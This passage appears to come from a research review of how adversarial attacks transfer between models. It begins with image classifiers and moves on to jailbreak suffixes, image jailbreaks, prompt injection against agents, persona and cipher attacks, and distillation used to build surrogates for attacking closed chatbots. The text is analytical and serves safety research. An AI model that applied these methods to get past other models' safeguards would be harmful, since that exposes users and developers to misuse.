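The researchers described each network by 13 design choices and trained a statistical model to predict a pair's SAT from the choices on which the two networks differed. They then scrambled one choice at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The basic architecture (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The design of the input layer and the size of the input image mattered about as much as standard components such as the activation function. Depthwise convolution, a form of filtering that takes less computation, made little difference.

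This method can't fully separate design choices that usually occur together. All ten networks the study lists as pure transformers use the same activation function and type of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. If transformers share a vulnerability, the statistical model could attribute it to any of these features.

The input layer's importance also shows when the researchers sort the networks into ten clusters by SAT. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, falls into the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T. Both begin by cutting the picture into 4-by-4-pixel patches, but they also use the same normalization and activation function, so the patches may not be the only reason. Most of the classic ResNets, whose input layer slides 7-by-7-pixel filters across the picture, form their own cluster.

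### Similarity and the benefit of combining networks

If SAT captures something general about two networks, combining dissimilar networks should correct more errors on ordinary images than combining similar ones. Hwang and colleagues tested this by averaging the outputs of each of the 2,346 pairs that the 69 networks can form. They measured the benefit as the error reduction rate, the fraction by which the pair's combined error rate falls below the average of its members' error rates. If two networks each err on 20% of images and their averaged output errs on 18%, the reduction is 10%.

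The correlation between SAT and error reduction was −0.32, so more similar pairs tended to benefit less. This supports the index, but similarity explains only about a tenth of the variance in the benefit (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The reported p-value is practically zero, but it overstates the certainty if it was calculated as though the pairs were independent, since each network appears in 68 of them.

Using SAT to choose networks brings only a small gain over choosing at random. Five networks from different clusters reduced the error by 14.11%, compared with 14.01% for five picked at random and 12.58% for five from a single cluster. Avoiding near-duplicates is useful, but random selection from a varied collection mostly does this anyway. SAT also correlates with how often attacked networks make the same mistake.

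The relation between SAT and distillation was less consistent. The researchers trained 25 small vision transformers, each on the outputs of a different teacher network. Teachers more similar to the student produced better students if they were transformers (correlation 0.70), but worse students if they were not (correlation −0.51). Only the second correlation was significant at the 5% level. The researchers suggest that a similar teacher is easier to imitate, while a very different one keeps the student from overfitting.

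### Comparing layers instead of attacks

Another way to measure the similarity of two networks is to compare their internal layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks process the same images, and for each layer, researchers calculate how similar its responses are for every pair of images. CKA then scores how closely the two layers' sets of similarities match, from 0 to 1. The networks don't need to use the same internal coordinates.

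In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether CKA predicts transfer among 20 convolutional networks, using 14 attack settings. They averaged CKA over layers to get one score per pair of networks, and also tried a version that compares only layers at similar depths. Neither score correlated consistently with transfer. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, had a CKA of 0.57 but one of the lowest transfer rates.

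A decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests, did better for some attacks. For targeted black-box attacks, it predicted the success rate to within one percentage point in 96% of cases. For all untargeted attacks together, it did worse than predicting the average every time. The tree's inputs also included the number of layers in each network, which could help it recognize particular networks and learn how fragile each one is. Its success on some attacks is therefore weak evidence that its predictions relied on similarity.

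The study's transfer rates are hard to interpret. Most of the attacks succeeded 89% to 94% of the time on other networks, compared with an average of about 87% on the networks they were built for. One multi-step attack transferred 46% of the time when untargeted and 75% when targeted, although producing a chosen wrong label should be harder than producing any wrong label. The paper doesn't state the data set or the limit on the perturbations. If the perturbations were large enough to fool almost any network, transfer rates would have varied little, leaving little for similarity between networks to explain.

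Even so, the study agrees with Demontis and colleagues that attacks built on simpler networks tend to transfer better. The version of CKA that compares layers at similar depths gave high scores within the ResNet and VGG families, and SAT also groups most of the ResNets together. The lack of a consistent correlation doesn't contradict SAT, because Hwang and colleagues found the largest differences between basic types of architecture, and Klause and Bunzel tested only one type. Their CKA scores also all lay between 0.32 and 0.57, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect.

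*Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) studies networks that learn new classes in stages, and tests attacks built on an earlier stage against the final one. When the two stages were closer together, attacks transferred more often, and the networks had more similar weights and more similar layers, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). Since all three rise together as training proceeds, the result doesn't show that similar layers cause the transfer.

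Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend that developers test a new network with attacks from at least one source model with high CKA (above about 0.55) and one with low CKA (below about 0.35). They cite the study by Klause and Bunzel as evidence that CKA can estimate attack success, but that study's mixed results don't support this claim. Testing with varied sources is still sensible, because no single source reveals all of a target's weaknesses.

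### What breaks the index

SAT assumes that an attack nearly always succeeds on the model it was built on. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the one-step attack built on ResNet-50 fooled that model only 49.2% of the time, but it fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time. By this measure, VGG-16 would be more similar to ResNet-50 than ResNet-50 is to itself, though some of VGG-16's errors may be on photographs it mislabels even without the attack.

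Attacks tuned for transfer cause the opposite problem, because they push every score towards the maximum. The plain ten-step attack fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and ViT 7.5%, or 3.60 and 2.01 on SAT's logarithmic scale. With OPS, the rates are 98.8% and 90.6%, or 4.59 and 4.51, so the difference between the two models almost disappears.

Changing the attack affects the order of the targets much less than the gaps between their scores. OPS ranks the benchmark's seven undefended targets in the same order as the plain attack, except for two swaps between neighbours. This fits a check by Hwang and colleagues, who recomputed SAT for eight networks with other strong attacks, including two designed to transfer. The scores from one of the strongest, AutoAttack, correlated at 0.98 with the originals. SAT can therefore rank pairs fairly reliably, but interpreting a score of 15% requires knowing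 which attack produced it.

Scores for adversarially trained networks are harder to interpret, because these networks resist many of the attacks built on them. Hwang and colleagues compared five such networks, all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and found an average SAT of 3.15, or about 23%. They concluded that different methods of adversarial training make networks about as different as other changes of training regime do. But if only half the attacks built on such a network fool it, even an exact copy would score only 50%. A rate of 23% would then be nearly half the maximum, which suggests much more similarity than the same score between ordinary networks.

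The benchmark's results for its adversarially trained network are distorted in a different way, because they include the network's ordinary errors. These probably make up most of its error rate under three of the four attacks in the table. The rate stayed close to 40% under all three, even though their success on other targets varied widely. All but one of the targeted methods produced the chosen label on this network in at most 0.3% of cases. SAT would remove the ordinary errors by using only images that both networks label correctly.

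Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained networks are especially vulnerable to attacks built on one another. They used four architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attacks could change pixels by up to 16 levels. These are the targets' average error rates on 2,000 images:

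| Source | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 73.4% | 86.8% |

Replacing ordinary sources with adversarially trained ones multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.4 on ordinary targets and by about 6.1 on adversarially trained ones. If the odds depended only on attack strength and target fragility, the two factors would be equal, so the table contains a substantial pair term. The rates include errors that the targets would make without an attack, but removing them would probably widen the difference. The effect also appears in more than one type of architecture. Attacks between adversarially trained convolutional networks reduced the target's accuracy to 9.0%, and attacks between adversarially trained transformers reduced it to 12.0%.

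Attacks generated on ordinary networks transfer worst to adversarially trained ones, so a developer who measured similarity only with those attacks would miss the weakness that adversarially trained networks share. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to learn similar robust features.

The index also depends on what the attacker can change. Gupta and colleagues trained several ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each about 95% accurate. Perturbations of the image's pixels transferred between the classifiers, but perturbations of one network's internal activations harmed that network and did not seem to transfer to new ones. The same networks can therefore look similar or unrelated, depending on which kind of attack is used.

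## Experiments with optimized prompts and images on language models

### Suffixes that worked on closed chatbots

The best-known evidence that jailbreaks transfer between language models comes from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. They used a search program to find suffixes that made open models more likely to begin by agreeing to a harmful request. They built each suffix on 25 requests at once, to make it a universal attack, and on several source models at once, to help it transfer. Two of the suffixes came from a pair of Vicuna models, and a third came from the same pair plus two models called Guanaco. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to five closed models. These are the percentages of requests that succeeded:

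| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with a short hand-written addition | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

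The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined together. Without a suffix, the models answered few or none of the requests, so the suffixes clearly had an effect on all the models except perhaps Claude 2. But with four suffixes to choose from, the attack succeeded about 40 times as often on GPT-3.5 as on Claude 2.

The columns are not fully comparable because the researchers took one response per prompt from the GPT and Claude models but eight from PaLM-2. They counted a PaLM-2 prompt as a success if any of the eight responses was harmful. If every PaLM-2 response had the same chance of being harmful, a 36.1% success rate over eight responses would correspond to a chance of about 5% per response.

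When the researchers added Guanaco to the source models, the odds of success rose about 23-fold on Claude 1 but fell by about a fifth on GPT-4. This difference looks like a pair term, but it could be a peculiarity of the only suffix that came from the larger group of sources.

Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and was therefore partly a distilled copy of it. They propose testing this by distilling other closed models in the same way. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also worked on PaLM-2, and the researchers think that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses anyway. Claude's chat website seemed to have a separate filter that blocked some prompts before they reached the model, though Claude's programming interface did not. Such a filter can stop an attack from transferring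 even if both models have the same weakness.

The suffixes often succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the open models tested. The short hand-written addition worked just as well on one of these models, Pythia-12B, so the suffixes' success there is only weak evidence that Pythia shares vulnerabilities with Vicuna. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, a sign that the suffix was starting to overfit to its source models, as plain multi-step attacks on image classifiers do.

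### A re-test on open models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested whether such suffixes transfer reliably among 13 open models. Six, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had received safety training by preference optimization, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had received no such training.

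They measured the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, which removes the requests a model would have answered anyway. They counted negative differences as zero, so an average of zero means no suffix raised the rate. They also replaced the phrase matching used in the earlier work with a language model that judges whether a reply is harmful.

They built three suffixes on each of the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and tested them on 25 requests. Suffixes from two of the groups transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes built only on Vicuna transferred to Guanaco-7B. Transfer was poorest to the preference-optimized models, and the average increase in attack success was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling.

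Preference optimization doesn't explain the whole pattern. The suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which is not in the preference-optimized group. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, even though OpenAI used preference optimization for it, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They treat both results cautiously because OpenAI may have changed the models or added filters since the original experiment.

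The researchers next built suffixes on the preference-optimized models themselves and again found no consistent transfer. This result is weaker evidence because many of the suffixes barely worked on the models they were built on. Suffixes built on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three produced no harmful answers. A suffix that fails on its source model can't be used to test what that model has in common with others. The researchers limited each search to 24 hours, and some searches did not finish.

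The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The highest rates in the first paper count an attack as successful if any of four suffixes works, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try them all. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, which better indicates what a single search will produce. They say that suffixes that transfer to preference-optimized models may exist, but that the search doesn't find them reliably.

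The titles also use "universal" in different senses. Zou and colleagues mean that a suffix works across many requests, while Meade and colleagues mean that it works across models. Meade and colleagues also found good evidence of universality across requests. A suffix that worked on a model without preference optimization usually also worked on that model for new requests, including ones on quite different subjects.

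Two models can refuse the same requests when not under attack and still differ greatly in vulnerability. In one experiment, Meade and colleagues trained a basic version of Llama 2 to imitate the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. Without any attack, the imitator gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average over five test sets, and the original gave none. But the search found effective suffixes for the imitator within its first few steps, while the original was much harder to attack.

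The choice of suffix may explain some of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues built 100 suffixes for each request, starting the search from a different random point each time. Success varied with the model, the request and the suffix, and some suffixes built for one request also worked on many others. The two earlier papers used one to three suffixes per group of sources, which is a small sample given this variation.

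*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found a similar gap between universality and transfer in attacks on agents that handle tasks such as e-mail and banking. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. Injections optimized over many tasks also worked on new tasks and in new domains, but those built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

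GPT-5 was also hard to attack directly. Hofer and colleagues used a method that queries the target model and uses its responses to improve the injection. It succeeded about 5% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 45.2% on the small model Qwen3-4B. The lack of transfer to GPT-5 is therefore better evidence of GPT-5's robustness than of its differences from the small models.

### Images that beat only their own sources

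A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In the most common design, an image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called the connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Adversarial images transfer well between classifiers, so one might expect image jailbreaks to transfer at least as well as suffixes.

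Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found the opposite. They tested more than 40 open vision-language models, many from the Prismatic collection, whose models combine different encoders, language models and training data. For each of 30 source models, they optimized an image to make the model answer a wide range of harmful requests. A language model then graded how harmful and helpful the answers were.

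The images always worked on the models they were optimized against, usually within 500 search steps. They had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or language model with the original. Safety training made no visible difference to transfer.

Optimizing an image against several models at once didn't improve transfer, though the same approach greatly improves transfer between classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on new requests but failed on every model outside it. Finding an image that jailbroke eight models took about as many steps as finding one that jailbroke a single model. An image can apparently contain separate attacks on eight models without using any weakness they all share.

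The researchers then looked for transfer between models that were almost the same:

- **Extra training data.** Four models started from identical weights and trained on the same data, but three of them also received additional data. An image built on the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Roughly one third to three fifths of the effect therefore transferred.
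- **Longer training.** An image built on a model after one pass through its training data worked less and less well on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack, so only about a sixth of the original effect was left.
- **A different order of training.** Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images did not transfer from a model trained the second way to one trained the first way, although both had started from identical weights.

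Images transferred strongly only when the researchers optimized them against eight models closely related to the target at once. These images scored almost as high on the target as on the models they were optimized against, except when the target was the model whose training began with the connector alone.

These results suggest that image jailbreaks are sensitive to very small differences between models. If so, transfer is a strict test of similarity, because models must be nearly identical to pass it, and models that fail may still share other weaknesses. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they note that a different search might have found them.

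One possible explanation they offer is that an image gives the search too much freedom. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible 20-token suffixes, but there are about 10¹·⁹ ᵐⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many images available, the search can easily find one that exploits a quirk of a single model. But this freedom can't be enough to prevent transfer. An attack on an ImageNet classifier that changes each number in a 224-by-224 image by at most 16 levels still has more than 10²²⁸ ᵗʰᵒᵘˢᵃⁿᵈ options, and such attacks often transfer.

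### Do attacks on inputs transfer better?

Gupta and colleagues propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models use similar internal coordinates. They argue that in a vision-language model of the common design, only text counts as input in this sense. The connector turns an image into lists of numbers for the language model, and each connector does this in its own way. A jailbreak image would then act much like a direct change to the model's internal activity, so it would transfer only between models with similar internal coordinates.

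They tested the first half of this idea on 16 Prismatic models, the collection that had resisted image jailbreaks. They built text suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14, without images. Some suffixes succeeded 100% of the time on some targets, though the same suffix could succeed 0% of the time on others. Transfer seemed stronger to models with the same language model as the sources, and having the same image encoder made little or no difference.

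This is better evidence than a comparison between old text attacks and new image attacks, because the models come from the same collection. Text jailbreaks can transfer between these models, so the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer doesn't mean the models share no weaknesses. But the two experiments used different searches, so they don't isolate the effect of attacking through text.

If the second half of the idea is right, attacks on internal representations should transfer when two models' coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model further on three data sets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 closely related models. Soft prompts consistently transferred between these copies, although they had mostly failed to transfer between separately developed models.

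The models' internal similarity was measured by cosine and by centered kernel alignment (CKA). The average cosine between two models' internal responses to the same text was above 0.9 for pairs of related copies and below 0.05 for separately developed models. CKA was above 0.99 for the copies and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for separately developed models. Cosine is the more relevant measure for this kind of attack because CKA can be high even when two models use different coordinates.

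The researchers found that no two of the vision-language models they compared had similar coordinates just after the connector. They then skipped the encoder and connector, and optimized the numbers that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the obstacle to transfer lies in the connector. An attacker who can only upload a picture couldn't carry them out.

The exceptions that Schaeffer and colleagues found fit this account well. Models that start from the same connector and receive similar training should still have similar coordinates, and a jailbreak image partly transfers between them. Longer training changes the coordinates, and transfer declines. Training the connector alone first may change the coordinates in a different way, and transfer disappears.

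Other results fit this explanation less well. Another team had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which combine pictures and text from the start instead of joining a separate encoder to a language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't test this. Their explanation also depends on treating an image as an input when a classifier receives it but as an internal change when a vision-language model does. If researchers decide which kind of attack an image is only after seeing whether it transfers, no result could contradict the theory. For models with the usual separate encoder, though, the theory is testable, because it predicts that an image built on one model should not jailbreak another with a very different connector.

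### Newer image attacks

Later attacks contradict that prediction for some models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, measured how often a single image built on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B, together with a change to the text, made other models answer harmful requests. These are the success rates on one set of requests:

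| Model | No attack | Changed text without the image | Changed text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (source) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

LLaVA has the highest success rate but gives the least evidence that the image transfers, because the changed text accounts for nearly all of its successes. On the other three targets, the image raised the rate by 28 to 62 percentage points. GLM comes from a different developer and a separate model family, so a close relationship to the source model can't explain its result.

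Cui and colleagues believe that their image works on several models because it contains patterns that many vision-language models learn to recognize. If so, whether an attack targets inputs or internal representations may matter less than the distinction between features and bugs drawn in work on classifiers. An image containing patterns that all the models recognize could transfer even though their internal representations use different coordinates, but one that exploits the quirks of a single connector would fail on other models.

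The same attack had little or no success on two closed models that were more capable. Its success rates alone overstate transfer, because both models answered some of the requests without any attack. GPT-5 answered 24% of the requests without the attack and 26% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 30% without it and 20% with it, so the attack appears to have made Claude safer.

Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. All the percentages in this test are even numbers, which would fit a sample of 50 requests. With that sample size, GPT-5 would have answered one more request under attack and Claude five fewer.

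Even the difference between the two rates doesn't show whether the attack changed which requests succeeded. With 50 requests, GPT-5 would have answered 12 without the attack and 13 with it. The 13 could be the original 12 plus one new request, in which case the attack overcame one of 38 refusals. They could also be 13 requests that GPT-5 had previously refused, in which case the attack overcame 13 refusals and caused 12 new ones. Readers could tell these cases apart only if researchers published the results for each request.

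An attack can make a model less likely to answer. On another set of requests in the same study, LLaVA answered 80.3% without an attack but only 20.6% under an older attack built on Qwen2-VL. Someone who saw only the 20.6% figure might conclude that one attack in five had transferred.

Cui and colleagues think attacks transferred poorly to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because these models differ greatly in size from the source model. Their smaller experiments partly support this, since transfer generally improved with larger sources and worsened with larger targets. But size could affect both the strength of an attack and the robustness of the target, so these results don't show that large and small models have different weaknesses.

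*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu et al., October 2026) reported average success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro for images built with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. An earlier, hand-designed image attack succeeded 17.3% and 19.7% of the time on the same models. The newer attack did better in all 13 categories of harmful request.

The paper gives no success rate without an attack for either closed model, so it is unclear how much of the 41.9% and 47.1% the images caused. On one of the benchmarks that both 2026 studies used, Cui and colleagues measured no-attack success rates of 21% to 44% for six open models, while Zhang and colleagues measured 5% to 6% for three others. The attack added about 37 percentage points if GPT-5.6 would have answered 5% of the requests anyway, but only about 2 if the model would have answered 40%.

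These results also don't come from transfer alone, because the method uses information about how the target responded to earlier jailbreak images. A high success rate may partly reflect what the attacker learned about the target, as it did when Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on a target's answers.

The same study's results on open models suggest how much this information matters. Images built on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 74.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B itself. Removing either of the two parts of the method that use information about the target lowered the rates on the two targets to between 39% and 56%, still far above the 5% that these models answered without an attack. Because the other part was still in use each time, the experiment doesn't measure how well the images would transfer to a target the attacker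 knew nothing about.

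## Experiments that make two models more or less alike

Models that are alike in one way are usually alike in several. Two models from the same developer may share an architecture, most of their training data and a method of safety training, and if attacks transfer well between them, any of these could be the reason. Comparing more pairs of existing models doesn't solve this problem, but experiments that change how alike two models are can help. If similarity causes transfer, transfer should rise and fall with it. If both depend on a third factor, such as safety training, changing similarity alone should not affect transfer.

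Changing only the similarity between two models is hard, because training one to resemble the other can also make it more or less robust, which itself affects transfer. Ma and colleagues had this problem when aligning the gradients of two image networks also smoothed one of them.

### Similarity and transfer among existing models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, first looked for a correlation among 20 open language models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, had 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and had all received safety training. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each response on a scale from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten responses included both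 a 0 and a 1.

To measure how alike two models are, the researchers gave both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public data set. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each instruction, in a layer about four fifths of the way through the model. For each model, they then paired every instruction with the 100 others that produced the most similar activity. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one.

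Identical lists score 1, and random lists would score about 0.005. A score of 0.28 means the models share about 44 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours on average. The method works for models with different numbers of internal dimensions and different tokens, because it compares only which instructions are close together within each model.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target model had a higher average score on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. If two prompts that succeeded on the target scored 0.9 and 0.6 on the source, and two that failed scored 0.7 and 0.1, the successful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5. They calculated the AUROC in both directions for each pair of models and averaged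 the two values.

AUROC measures how well prompts' scores on one model predict which of them succeed on the other. Suppose 500 of 1,000 prompts beat the source model, and the target fails only on the ten that scored highest on the source. The AUROC is 1, but the transfer rate is only 2% (10 of 500). If the target instead fails on a random 90% of prompts, the AUROC is about 0.5 and the transfer rate is about 90%. A fragile target therefore gets a high transfer rate automatically, but not a high AUROC. However, AUROC can also be high just because some jailbreaks are stronger than others against every model.

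Pairs with more similar internal activity tended to have higher AUROCs. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs transferred well. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of those six are versions of the same 70-billion-weight Llama model. This is too little evidence to conclude that similarity matters more in larger models.

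Using harmless instructions keeps the two measurements separate. If the similarity score had been based on jailbreak prompts, it might partly have measured whether both models were about to refuse. But a score based on harmless text can miss differences in how models handle harmful prompts. An audience member at Angell's talk pointed out that a model should represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after it learns to refuse, although its responses to harmful ones change completely. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible.

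Internal similarity isn't necessary for transfer either. Rotating a model's internal coordinates, as in the proof by Gupta and colleagues, would not change the neighbour lists. But stretching the internal space in some directions and adjusting the next layer to undo the stretching would change the lists and lower the similarity score. The model would still fail on exactly the same jailbreaks.

### Training one model on another's harmless answers

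Most of the similar pairs were models from the same family, which could explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models from different families and made each pair more alike by distillation, training a smaller student model on a larger teacher's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. Such training tends to weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers also trained the student on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests. When they left out the refusals, according to Angell, distillation completely broke the student's safety training. They never sent the teacher a harmful request during distillation.

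Qwen 2.5 14B changed the most. Its similarity to its teacher, Gemma 2 27B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the two models then shared about 59 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours, up from 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, in which Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B. These gains are large, because few pairs of existing models scored above 0.5.

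The researchers then measured transfer from the student to the teacher, the direction an attacker would use against a closed model. They selected the jailbreaks whose average score on the student was above a threshold and calculated how well those jailbreaks worked on the teacher, instead of using AUROC as before. They repeated this with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. With the original set of 33 strategies, transfer rose in all three pairs and at every threshold, though Angell described the gains as somewhat marginal in the smaller models.

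They also optimized new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and those from the distilled student always transferred better. The gain was small for the smallest pair, close to 50% in relative terms for the next and larger still for the largest. The three pairs also differ in model family and in how similar they were before distillation, so size may not explain this pattern.

The results support Zou and colleagues' suggestion that attacks built on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Training on harmless answers alone can apparently make a model a better source for attacks on its teacher. Blocking harmful requests to a model would therefore not prevent an attacker from building a useful surrogate.

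### Does similarity explain the increase?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways. One important strength of the experiment is that the teacher never changes, so it can't have become more fragile. With the original set of jailbreaks, the same prompts work on the teacher before and after the student is trained, so transfer can only rise if the student fails on different prompts.

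Distillation can raise the transfer rate from student to teacher without giving the student any of the teacher's weaknesses. Suppose the student fails on 1,000 prompts before distillation. Of these, 300 use one template that never works on the teacher, and 350 of the other 700 work on the teacher, so the transfer rate is 35%. If distillation teaches the student to resist that template, the student fails on only the other 700 prompts, and the transfer rate rises to 50%. Both models still fail on the same 350 prompts. They have become more alike only because the student lost a weakness that the teacher didn't have.

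Something like this happened in one of the three pairs. A well-known template that asks the model to play an amoral character worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average score of almost 0.9, but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After learning from Llama's harmless answers and its own refusals, Qwen became much more resistant to the template. Angell found this more interesting than the rise in transfer, but said, when asked, that there was not enough evidence to tell whether Qwen had learned its resistance from Llama or gained it as a side effect of further training.

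Testing the student's jailbreaks on several unrelated models as well as on the teacher could show whether distillation makes the two models more alike or only makes the student more robust. If the student becomes more robust in general, only strong attacks will still work on it, and those should transfer better to every target. If transfer rises mainly to the teacher, the pair term has grown, meaning the two models have more in common. Another useful control would be to train the same student on a different teacher's answers and measure transfer to the original teacher.

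The timing also leaves room for doubt about whether similarity fully explains transfer. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer kept rising. Angell and colleagues suggest that the curves differ because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. The student could also have been learning something else that affects transfer, such as the teacher's style of answering or how it handles borderline requests.

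In another experiment, distilling a Llama model into a smaller Llama barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already closely related. If transfer depends on similarity, transfer between these two models should barely change either, which provides another test.

Imitating a model's answers doesn't always reproduce its vulnerabilities. The Llama 2 imitator that Meade and colleagues trained was much easier to attack than the original. The two studies measure different things, since attacks developed on an imitator can work well on the original even if the imitator is less robust. Still, the contrast is a reason not to generalize from three pairs, each trained only once and with the same settings.

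### Persona and cipher attacks

Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks transferred far more often than cipher attacks. Persona attacks present a request as part of a role or a plausible situation, such as research or education. Cipher attacks disguise the request's wording, for example by encoding the text or removing its vowels. The researchers explain that persona attacks use ordinary language, which all the models represent in similar ways, while cipher attacks exploit the quirks of individual models.

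Another possible reason is that persona attacks are stronger. Angell reported that they were the most successful type as well as the most transferable. Showing that persona attacks exploit something models share would require comparing each type's transfer rate with its own base rate.

Cipher attacks can also fail without a refusal, because the model can't decode the disguised request. Angell described replies in which a model misunderstood the request and offered something harmless. If two models have the same weakness in their safety training but only one can read the cipher, the attack won't transfer. Two models that decode equally well could also both give harmful help because neither learned to refuse encoded requests.

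Before distillation, the role-play template that stopped working on the distilled Qwen worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and some of the Gemma 2 models. A persona attack can therefore exploit a weakness that only some models have, even if those models come from more than one family.

Persona and cipher attacks may work by the same mechanism even though they transfer differently. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a direction in a model's internal activity, extracted from one class of jailbreaks, can be used to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. Effective jailbreaks also noticeably reduced how harmful the prompt appeared in the model's internal representation. If persona and cipher attacks both have this effect, they may differ mainly in how reliably they produce it on a new model.

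### How unlike do two models have to be?

Researchers have also done the opposite, making models less alike and checking whether attacks stop transferring. They have tried this mainly with ensembles of image classifiers, which combine the outputs of several networks. An ensemble is hard to attack only if one perturbation can't fool most of its members. An obvious method is to train the members to have perpendicular input gradients, which should stop small perturbations from transferring if the derivation by Demontis and colleagues holds.

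*TRS* (2021) shows that making two networks' gradients perpendicular isn't enough to stop attacks from transferring between them. The networks' decision boundaries can lie almost on top of each other but zigzag so that the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. An attack that goes a little past one boundary then crosses the other too. To rule this out, the networks also have to be smooth. The paper defines a network as β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the input moves.

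The paper proves an upper limit on how often a targeted attack can transfer between two networks F and G. Suppose the attack changes an image by at most ε in length. To succeed on a network, it has to bring the loss for the attacker's chosen label below the loss for the correct label. If no gradient is longer than B, the attack can lower the loss for the chosen label by at most about εB.

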